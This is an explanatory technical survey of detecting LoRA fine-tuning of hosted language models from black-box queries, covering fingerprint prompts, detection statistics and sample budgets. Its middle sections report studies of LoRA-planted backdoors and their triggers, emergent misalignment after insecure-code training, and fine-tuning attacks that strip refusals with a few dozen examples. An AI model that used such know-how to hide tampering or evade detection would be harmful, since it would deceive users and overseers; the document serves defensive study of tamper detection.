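# Detecting LoRA fine-tuning of large language models from black-box queries, and how many optimised fingerprints are needed

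## LoRA, black-box access and the detection problem

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning a large language model with relatively little computation. The trainer keeps the model's original weights (the numbers set by its earlier training) fixed and adds a small trained correction to them. Black-box detection of LoRA means trying to tell, from a model's answers alone, whether someone has added such a correction. Researchers first tried probing models with inputs unusually sensitive to weight changes in 2019, on image classifiers.

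In a typical case, a company trains a model and uploads it to a cloud host, which sells access through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns text. The company's customers want to know whether the host still serves the model unchanged. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host can't be trusted. It might swap in a compressed version to save money, or an intruder might fine-tune the model on poisoned data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off. *RESF* therefore has the owner prepare some prompts in advance whose answers are sensitive to changes in the model. A trusted third party stores these "fingerprints" with the original model's answer probabilities, and anyone can later send the prompts to the API and compare its answers with the stored probabilities.

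The worry has some basis. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times in 2025. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Neither case involved LoRA, but outsiders had no routine way of catching either. The makers of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 released a checking tool with it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that publishing a model is "only half the battle" if other hosts then run it badly.

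A stricter method is to prove cryptographically which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that does this, but it requires the host's cooperation and had an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving. With that much overhead, most users will have to rely on the answers alone.

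### What LoRA changes

A language model consists largely of big weight matrices that multiply the numbers passing through it. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping each original matrix W₀ fixed and learning an addition of restricted form:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is usually much smaller than d and k, and the constant α scales the update.

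*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8. B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, against 16,777,216 in W₀, so the trainer adjusts one number for every 256 in the original matrix. Adding BA still changes practically every entry of W₀, because BA is itself a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. But the rank limits the update to changing the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. The update also responds only to the part of the input that lies along the eight rows of A, so an input orthogonal to all eight rows produces the same output as before.

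Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the original. At this point no test could distinguish them. The difference then grows by an amount that depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

Once training ends, the operator can add the update BA to W₀ and store a single matrix. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs just as fast, so the update can't be detected from response times. The operator can also subtract BA and add a different update, which Hu and colleagues describe as a quick operation. A rank-4 update to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 took up only 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. A host could therefore serve an altered model one day and the original the next, and a test that found no change on the second day would not show which model was served on the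 first.

### From a prompt to a distribution

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. The serving software samples one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1.

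In the RESF paper, Hu and colleagues illustrate a fingerprint with a prompt that draws "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. If those figures hold at temperature 1, they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and the probability of "Yes" approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Above temperature 1, the three probabilities become closer to each other. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures the spread. With natural logarithms, it is 0.90 at temperature 1 and 0.59 at temperature 0.5, and it reaches zero when one token is certain. A host that changes the temperature will therefore shift the answers without changing the model's weights, and a usable detector has to allow for that.

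### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Sampling is the obvious reason that identical requests return different answers. Out of a hundred requests with the prompt above, "Yes" would appear about 60 times, give or take five. In practice, answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software should then always take the top token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the remaining variation to server load, which users can't see or control. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the company requested 1,000 completions of the same prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature zero, it got 80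 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 completions, but at the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used arithmetic routines that keep the order fixed for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Rounding errors are a limited problem for a detector that reads only the first token, because they change that token only when the top two candidates are almost equally likely. But some detection methods search for prompts that produce such near-ties, because a small change to the weights can also change the first token on those prompts.

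Batching is not the only cause of nondeterminism. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent each request alone to keep batch size fixed, and studied what happens when a server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Reuse changes how many tokens the server computes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. Providers also spread requests over different GPUs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the logprobs fluctuated around their averages throughout. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in token probabilities, not just a difference between texts, and on that view it matters at every temperature.

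### The statistical test

An unchanged model's answers vary, so a single odd answer is weak evidence of a change, and detection becomes a hypothesis test. θ₀ denotes all the weights of the original model, and θ denotes those of the model now behind the API. The null hypothesis is θ = θ₀. The alternative is θ = θ₀ + Δ for some non-zero Δ, which for LoRA consists of the update (α/r)BA to every adapted matrix. The tester measures how far the new answers are from the stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

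A false positive is an alarm on an unchanged model, and a false negative is a failure to flag a changed one. The detection rate is the share of changed models that the test flags. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how often the test runs. A rate of 1% is fine for a single check before signing a contract, but an hourly check would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

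The number of requests needed to detect a LoRA update falls steeply as the shift in the model's answers grows. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "Yes" from 60% to 58% on one prompt. A tester needs roughly 5,000 requests to detect that change 90% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate. If the same update lowered "Yes" from 60% to 40% on another prompt, about 50 requests would be enough. Prompts should be chosen carefully because a shift ten times as large needs only a hundredth of the requests.

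Many studies report ROC AUC instead of a detection rate, because it doesn't depend on any one threshold. For their benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of each original model against itself and 1,000 of each altered variant against its original. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked test of an altered variant scores higher than a randomly picked test of an original against itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most altered models when the false-positive rate must be low. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to catching only about 30% of changed models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

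Researchers also disagree somewhat about the null hypothesis. Hu, Bai and colleagues state it in terms of weights, while Chauvin and colleagues (2025) state it in terms of outputs. Under the output version, two APIs are the same if their answers have the same distribution for every prompt, so a new GPU that shifts the answers counts as a change. This version is closer to what an outsider can establish, because weights can change without affecting answers to the tested prompts, and answers can change for reasons other than the weights. An alarm on a model with a LoRA update is a successful detection, but the tester can't tell from the alarm alone whether LoRA, compression or a new system prompt triggered it.

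### Access when making fingerprints and when using them

A tester with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute how the output changes with each one. A tester with grey-box access sees the text and the token probabilities, and one with black-box access sees only the text. Most commercial services don't offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

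Methods labelled "black-box" are often black-box in only one of two stages, making the fingerprints or using them. RESF needs the model's weights and their gradients to make its fingerprints, but only text to use them. Logprob tracking, the method of the 2025 study, sends an arbitrary prompt, so it never needs the weights, but it needs logprobs at both stages. B3IT, the 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs only text at both stages. It finds its prompts by sending many candidates to the API and keeping those that produce more than one answer at the lowest temperature.

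This affects who can run a check. RESF assumes that the model's owner is trusted but the host is not. That assumption fits a company that runs its model on rented servers, or an open-weight model that anyone can download. The owner and host of a closed commercial model are usually the same firm. A customer who suspects that firm cannot make optimised fingerprints and would have to rely on the ones the firm supplies.

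### Tamper detection and ownership fingerprinting

The word "fingerprint" is also used for prompts that help show whether a rival has copied a model. The answers to these prompts must survive whatever the rival did to disguise the copy. In *Hey, That's My Model!*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) train a model to give set replies to secret questions, and they require the replies to survive fine-tuning and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Two correct replies out of ten are enough to establish ownership. Such a fingerprint would be useless for detecting LoRA, because a good one gives the same reply before and after fine-tuning.

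*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) criticises an earlier method, TRAP, because its optimised prompts identify one exact model and miss fine-tuned derivatives. That is a weakness for verifying ownership, but it would be useful for detecting tampering. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses fingerprints for both purposes under a single heading, so a high success rate for "LLM fingerprinting" may not show that a method can detect LoRA fine-tuning.

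Model substitution is a more closely related problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that bill for one model and run another, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for this at relays, using 16 models from 10 families. A different model is usually a much larger change than a LoRA update, so success in detecting substitution carries over only partly to LoRA. Both studies also point out that the host may send only some requests to the other model, which would complicate LoRA detection too. If 16% of requests reach the altered version, a shift of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 3, and the tester needs roughly forty times as many requests.

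### What "few" counts

Claims that a method needs only a few prompts can refer to the number of distinct fingerprints, the number of times the tester sends each one, or the number of tokens read from each answer. RESF's best-known result, 98.80% detection with five optimised fingerprints, allows up to 100 requests for each fingerprint. Logprob tracking sends one prompt ten times. Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that Chauvin and colleagues used for comparison, reads whole passages of text. Counting only the requests to the model under suspicion, the budgets look like this:

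| Check | Distinct prompts | Requests per prompt | Output tokens per request | Output tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESF, one fingerprint | 1 | up to 100 | 1 | up to 100 |
| RESF, five fingerprints | 5 | up to 100 | 1 | up to 500 |
| Logprob tracking | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 10 | up to 50 | up to 12,500 |

RESF can also use two or three tokens per answer, but the search for each fingerprint then takes longer. The ten tokens used in logprob tracking aren't directly comparable with RESF's 500, because each comes with a list of probabilities that a black-box tester would have to estimate by repeating the query many times.

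## What a small LoRA update does to a model's behaviour

The number of requests a tester needs depends on how much an update changes the model's answers. An update can be small in rank, training examples or training steps, but none of these determines how much the answers change. Some very small updates remove most of a model's refusals, while others leave nearly every ordinary answer unchanged.

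### Traces of the training data in ordinary answers

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, looked for the effects of LoRA in answers to harmless questions. Rane fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, 36 times, twice on each of 18 public datasets from five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose). Every run used rank 16, and all but one used the same budget of 1.5 million training tokens. Rane then gave each model the same 200 bland prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine", kept up to 64 tokens of each answer, and reduced the answers to 455 numbers per model. Most of these came from an average sentence embedding, a numerical summary of what the answers were about. The rest covered answer length, common tokens and entropy.

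Rane then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the domain of each model's training data. Two models trained on the same dataset are very similar, so a classifier trained on one can identify the other's domain without learning anything general about medicine or code. To prevent this, Rane used a leave-one-dataset-out protocol, which holds out both models trained on one dataset, fits the classifier to the other 34, predicts the domain of the two, and repeats this for all 18 datasets. The classifier was right for 23 of the 36 models, or 64%, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was also 64% using the text alone, without the entropy figures, which require token probabilities.

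Rank made no difference to these predictions, which were based on the models' answers. Rane trained ten more models at ranks 8 and 64, on one dataset per domain. The classifier gave each dataset the same label at ranks 8, 16 and 64, even though rank 64 has eight times as many trained weights as rank 8. Four of the five labels were correct. A second classifier, which used summary statistics of the weights, assigned all five models to medicine at rank 64 because the change in rank had altered those statistics.

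The study is small, and it cost at most $30 of cloud computing. Two models trained on the same data aren't independent evidence, so the fairer confidence interval resamples whole datasets. It runs from 42% to 86%. Five datasets are also too few to show that rank never matters. More importantly, the classifier was tested only on identifying the kind of fine-tuning, not on distinguishing a fine-tuned model from the original, so the 64% is not a detection rate and comes with no false-positive rate. The method also uses 200 answers of 64 tokens, or 12,800 output tokens, which is about 25 times the most that RESF reads with five fingerprints.

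### Emergent misalignment at low rank

Narrow training can have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with deliberate security holes, and the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers roughly 20% of the time.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how the effect depends on rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B for one pass over 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA at four ranks and full fine-tuning. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and had another language model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The last column below adds a calculation of how many answers a tester would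 have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

| Update to Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned answers | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 28 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 39 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 58 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 229 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 880 |

The most restricted update therefore did the most visible damage. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a rank-1 update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. In their account, training instead strengthens a kind of villainous persona that the model already has, because this is easier and also produces some insecure code. A higher-rank update can learn the narrow skill without strengthening the persona. Their measurements of the model's internal activations are consistent with this. The rank-1 update moved the activations towards the direction associated with misaligned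 answers, higher ranks moved them less that way, and full fine-tuning moved them slightly in the opposite direction.

After full fine-tuning, the model often replied to everyday questions with code, though its answers did not become hostile. A tester looking for misalignment would find almost nothing, but would probably notice the change quickly by comparing the answers with the original model's, so the misalignment rate is a poor guide to how detectable an update is.

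The rank pattern may not hold for other models. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Results also vary between runs. A separate set of rank-32 results on the 32-billion-parameter model showed 3.4% misalignment instead of 5.1%. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the main direction in which training shifted internal activations was almost the same at ranks 4, 16 and 128.

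The training data seem to matter more than the rank. Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16 on samples of 1,000 examples. The model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2% of the time after training on plausible but risky professional advice. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar gap with full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model, where bad medical advice led to about 22% misaligned answers and insecure code to almost none.

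A rank-1 update can also be large, because its size depends partly on the constant α in the LoRA formula. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which re-tests emergent misalignment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, follows earlier work in giving its single rank-1 adapter an α of 256, compared with 64 for its rank-32 adapters. Under the usual α/r scaling, that multiplies BA by 256 at rank 1 and by only 2 at rank 32. A result from such an adapter shows that an update in one direction can be enough to change behaviour broadly, but not that a small update in that direction would be.

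### How few examples weaken refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens, using 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine attack methods. They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 on which more compliant, detailed and persuasive answers score higher. They also gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to check that the attack hadn't damaged the model's general abilities.

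For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the team tried 40 combinations of settings, including ranks from 8 to 64 for LoRA. They kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. LoRA training on 1,350 harmful examples reached an average harmfulness score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the models with special defences against tampering.

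These figures are for an attacker who picks the best of 40 attempts, so a typical LoRA update will do less harm. Because the search varied rank along with the other settings, the averages can't show whether rank 8 does less harm than rank 64.

The same study has some evidence that an attacker needs little data. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, each the best of 30 attempts. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best runs scored about 0.63 with 64 examples and only about 0.7 with 3,000, so most of the damage LoRA could do there came from the first few dozen examples. A weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and with only 2% of the data harmful, still scored between 0.39 and 0.56 on three 8-billion-parameter models before any defences were tuned against it.

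Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,350 passages from a collection of books and found that harmfulness rose, while the models lost little ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after this training, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks. A host who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose may therefore change its refusals unintentionally.

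Updates like these are easy to miss on a standard quality check. For a model that starts at 45% on MMLU-Pro, a 10% relative loss means about 25 more wrong answers out of 560. Harmful requests are a better test because the update has its largest effect on them. If the original model nearly always starts its reply to a request with a refusal and the altered one nearly always complies, a few first tokens would be enough to tell them apart.

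### Backdoors and ordinary prompts

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants to avoid this kind of exposure, so the model should behave normally for everyone who doesn't know the trigger, including anyone testing it with harmful requests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack that splits its trigger across different parts of the prompt and activates only when every piece of the trigger is present. With about 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked every time on one dataset, with no significant loss of accuracy and a false-trigger rate below 2.06%.

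Hasan and Hossain wanted to find backdoors without knowing the trigger or having the original model. They used rank-8 LoRA adapters to plant backdoors in six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 taught the model to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. They then compared two ways of searching, both starting from 20 ordinary prompts such as "Tell me a joke". The baseline sent each prompt ten times. Their alternative, self-feeding, sent each prompt once, then used each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps.

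Repeating the prompt exposed the backdoor in 1 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Self-feeding exposed it in 23 of them, at least once in each of the six models except Gemma-3.

The loop works because it feeds the model's own output back to it as the user's message. The model then starts to write what users wrote in its training data, where 80% of user messages were triggers. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", Mistral drifted into short offers of help, wrote "i need the database credentials with full access" at the eighth step, and triggered its own backdoor at the ninth.

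This mechanism makes the result hard to generalise. Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the training data, not 80%, and they didn't test the loop at those rates. A model that has seen few triggers should be much less likely to write one. The reported precision of 92% is also misleadingly high for someone who has to accept or reject a whole model. Self-feeding raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, so at ten steps it flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain worked out that cut-off on the same chains they used to evaluate it.

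The backdoored models' ordinary replies were also shorter and less formal than the originals', a difference the search ignored. Asked "Can you help me?", the clean Granite model gave a polite reply of several sentences, while the backdoored one answered "of course! what do you need?" The same-prompt baseline counted this as a miss because it checked only for the names of attacks. A tester with stored answers from the original model might have caught the change without triggering the backdoor. It is unclear how much of this difference would survive a more careful attack, since an attacker could train on benign examples that match the original model's style.

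### Three sizes of a change

It helps to separate the size of a change in the weights, in ordinary behaviour and in the answer to one fingerprint. Size in the weights is the distance between the old numbers and the new ones. For answers, one common measure is the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions for a prompt x:

D(x) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ⁰(x)|

Here pᵢ⁰(x) is the original probability of token i and pᵢ(x) is the new one. D(x) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The change in ordinary behaviour is the average of D(x) over the prompts that users send. The change at a fingerprint is D(x) for that one prompt, which is the only change a first-token test of the fingerprint can detect.

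The three often grow and shrink together. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with increasing penalties for moving away from the original weights. As the penalty grew, the model's behaviour stayed closer to the original's, with the share of coherent answers rising from 59% to 99% and the rate of insecure code falling from 9.9% to zero.

But a large change in the weights can also leave an answer unchanged. Take a rank-1 update to a single matrix, ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input vector v, the layer's output changes by b(a·v). If a·v is zero for every token of a prompt, the answer stays exactly the same, however large b is. The same update would change the layer's output much more on a prompt for which a·v is large. A well-made backdoor similarly changes almost no answers except those to prompts containing its trigger. If the trigger appears in one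 of every million prompts and the other answers don't change, average D is at most one in a million, while D on a prompt with the trigger may be close to 1.

One of Hasan and Hossain's ordinary prompts happened to work as a fingerprint. They sent "I lost my credentials can you help" to the backdoored Mistral model ten times, and it triggered the backdoor every time. This was the only success of their same-prompt baseline. The other 19 prompts, also sent ten times each, never triggered the backdoor. The prompt worked because it resembled the triggers, which a tester wouldn't normally know in advance.

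An update that shifts the logits by the same amount on every prompt will still be easier to detect on some prompts than on others. Suppose it raises the logit of one token by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The token's probability would rise from 99% to about 99.1% on one prompt, but from 50% to about 52.5% on another. To detect the change 90% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, a tester would need roughly 95,000 requests with the first prompt and 3,400 with the second.

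## Theory: how the size of a weight change limits detection

For small updates, halving the change in the weights roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. This assumes that the update keeps the same direction as it shrinks. Two updates of the same size but different directions can differ enormously in how easy they are to detect.

### Why half the change needs four times the requests

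Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model answers with token y, and p(y) the probability after an update Δ to the weights. When a tester receives the answer y, log(p₀(y)/p(y)) measures how strongly it favours the original model over the altered one. Its average over the original model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log( p₀(y) / p(y) )

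The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the RESF paper, Hu and colleagues work out its value for a small Δ using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

log p(y) ≈ log p₀(y) + Δᵀg(y) + ½ ΔᵀC(y)Δ

Here g(y) lists the slopes of log p₀(y) with respect to every weight, and C(y) holds the second derivatives. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of Δ. When this goes into the formula for KL, the log p₀(y) terms cancel:

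KL ≈ −Δᵀ[Σ p₀(y)g(y)] − ½ Δᵀ[Σ p₀(y)C(y)]Δ

The first term is zero. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the function divided by its value, so p₀(y)g(y) is just the slope of the probability p₀(y). Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total, and the slopes add up to zero. That leaves

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F = −Σ p₀(y)C(y) is the Fisher information. F has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody could write it out for a language model. But the quantity ΔᵀFΔ, which this section calls the signal, is approximately a sum over tokens:

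ΔᵀFΔ ≈ Σ (p(y) − p₀(y))² / p₀(y)

Halving Δ halves each difference in probability, so it quarters the signal.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and an update raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.50 to 0.52. The signal is 0.02²/0.5 + 0.02²/0.5 = 0.0016, and KL is about half that, 0.0008. An update half the size raises the probability of "Yes" to about 0.51, which gives a signal of about 0.0004 and a KL of about 0.0002. The exact KL values differ from these by less than 0.1%.

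The approximation is much worse for rare tokens. If an update raised a token from 0.1% to 2%, the formula would give a KL of about 0.18, while the true value is about 0.016. The square law therefore applies to updates that slightly adjust existing probabilities, and is of little use for an update that makes a model comply where it used to refuse.

### The best possible test

A large KL divergence doesn't always mean that a test will succeed. Suppose a token has a 1% chance under the original model and no chance under the altered one. KL is then infinite, but the tester would learn almost nothing from a single answer. A prompt on which "Yes" rose from 50% to 90% would be more useful, even though its KL is finite. For a single answer, this example is an exception to Hu and colleagues' claim that the prompt with the largest KL always gives the most powerful test.

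The claim does hold for small changes and many requests, because of a theorem that Chauvin and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper. They write the update as Δ = εh, where h is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the change. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each token's probability changes with each weight. V is the covariance matrix of a single sampled answer, which describes the sampling noise. (Both leave out one token, whose probability follows from the rest.) The signal-to-noise ratio is then

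SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀV⁻¹Jh

The theorem covers a change that shrinks as the number of requests n grows, with ε = s/√n for some fixed positive s. If the change shrank more slowly, the best test would eventually always succeed, and if it shrank faster, even the best test would end up guessing. At exactly this rate, the lowest possible false-negative rate for a test with false-positive rate α approaches

Φ( Q_α − s × SNR(h) )

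Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Q_α is the value it exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate. For a given α, the power of the best possible test depends on the model, the prompt and the update only through s × SNR(h).

JᵀV⁻¹J is the same matrix as F, so if S is s × SNR(h), then S² is n × ΔᵀFΔ, the number of requests times the signal. In the proof, the best test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the answers and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. With many requests, the total follows a bell curve with standard deviation S for either model, centred on −S²/2 for the original and +S²/2 for the altered one. The two centres are S² apart, which is S standard deviations.

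To detect a change 90% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, the tester needs the curves to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard deviations apart. The number of requests is therefore

n ≈ 2.93² / ΔᵀFΔ ≈ 8.56 / ΔᵀFΔ

For the "Yes" or "No" prompt, this gives:

| Change in "Yes" | Signal | Requests for 90% detection | Detection rate with 5,350 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.0016 | 5,350 | 90% |
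| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.0004 | 21,400 | 43% |
| 0.50 to 0.505 | 0.0001 | 85,600 | 18% |

With a fixed budget, the detection rate falls towards the false-positive rate of 5% as the update shrinks.

These figures apply to a tester who knows both distributions in advance. A tester who doesn't know whether "Yes" will rise or fall needs about 6,570 requests instead of 5,350. If the tester must also estimate the original probabilities by sampling, and takes equally large samples from both models, each sample must be twice as big. Both requirements multiply the number of requests by a constant, so halving the update still quadruples the number needed.

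Answers to different prompts are separate evidence, and their signals add up. Five equally sensitive fingerprints sent 100 times each provide as much evidence as one of them sent 500 times. Using five also reduces the risk that every fingerprint is insensitive to a given update.

On a real service, some changes are too small to detect, however many requests a tester sends. The square law suggests otherwise because Chauvin and colleagues assume that the answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In practice, the probabilities of an unchanged model can drift with server load and hardware. If the probability of "Yes" drifts between 0.49 and 0.51 on an unchanged model, no number of requests will show that a reading of 0.51 came from an update.

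### How far LoRA moves the weights

In a 2025 study of logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues found that LoRA was harder to detect than full fine-tuning after the same number of training steps. To find out why, they measured how far each kind of training had moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Each step trained on a single example. The last column is calculated from their figures.

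| Training steps | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning | Full divided by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as full fine-tuning did in one step. If the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, the square law would imply that detecting one step of LoRA takes about nine million times as many requests as one step of full fine-tuning. The figures come from one small model. Chauvin and colleagues don't report whether they scaled the distances by the number of weights, so the ratios are more informative than the distances.

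Their explanation is that a low-rank update can't be as large as a full one. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, called its singular values. Its L2 norm, or overall size, is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The closest rank-8 matrix keeps only the eight largest pieces, so it has a smaller norm unless the original already had rank 8 or less. If LoRA training finds an update close to the best rank-8 approximation of the full one, that update will be smaller too. By the same argument, the distance should grow with rank, but the table covers only rank 8.

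The argument correctly predicts the direction of the difference but can't explain its size. No weight matrix in this model has a rank above 896, the width of its layers. The eight largest of 896 squared singular values must make up at least 8/896 of their total, so the best rank-8 approximation keeps at least √(8/896), or 9.4%, of the norm. Low rank alone could therefore make the update at most about 11 times smaller, but the measured gap after one step is a factor of 3,000.

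Part of the rest arises because Chauvin and colleagues attached their LoRA adapters only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens and hold about 9% of the model's weights. If full fine-tuning spread its changes evenly across the weights, the attention matrices would account for about 30% of the distance, so this restriction would explain a factor of a little over 3. Combined with the largest possible effect of low rank, this gives a factor of about 35, which still leaves a factor of about 85 unexplained after one step and 7 after 256.

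LoRA's starting point also matters, because the first step doesn't produce the best low-rank approximation. Let G be the gradient for one weight matrix, which gives the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and let η be the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, one step of full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. Because B starts at zero in LoRA, A receives no gradient at the first step and only B moves. With α equal to r, as it was here, the matrix changes by

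ΔW = −ηGAᵀA

The update therefore keeps only the part of G that lies along the eight random rows of A. Eight random directions out of 896 typically capture about 9% of the norm of an unrelated gradient. This is true even if most of the gradient lies along a few other directions that the best approximation would have kept. The update's size also scales with the squared length of A's rows, which is about a third under a common default. An optimiser that rescales gradients would give different figures, and Chauvin and colleagues don't name the one they used.

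They trained both kinds of model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the rate alone doesn't explain the gap. But LoRA users often choose rates around 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, so the table probably understates how far a typical LoRA run moves the weights in the same number of steps. Hu and colleagues don't report the learning rate of the LoRA updates in their RESF experiments, which makes those updates hard to place on this scale.

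Rounding also matters when the learning rate is low. Chauvin and colleagues updated and ran their models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adding less than half that amount to a weight of 0.02 and storing the result in BF16 leaves the weight unchanged.

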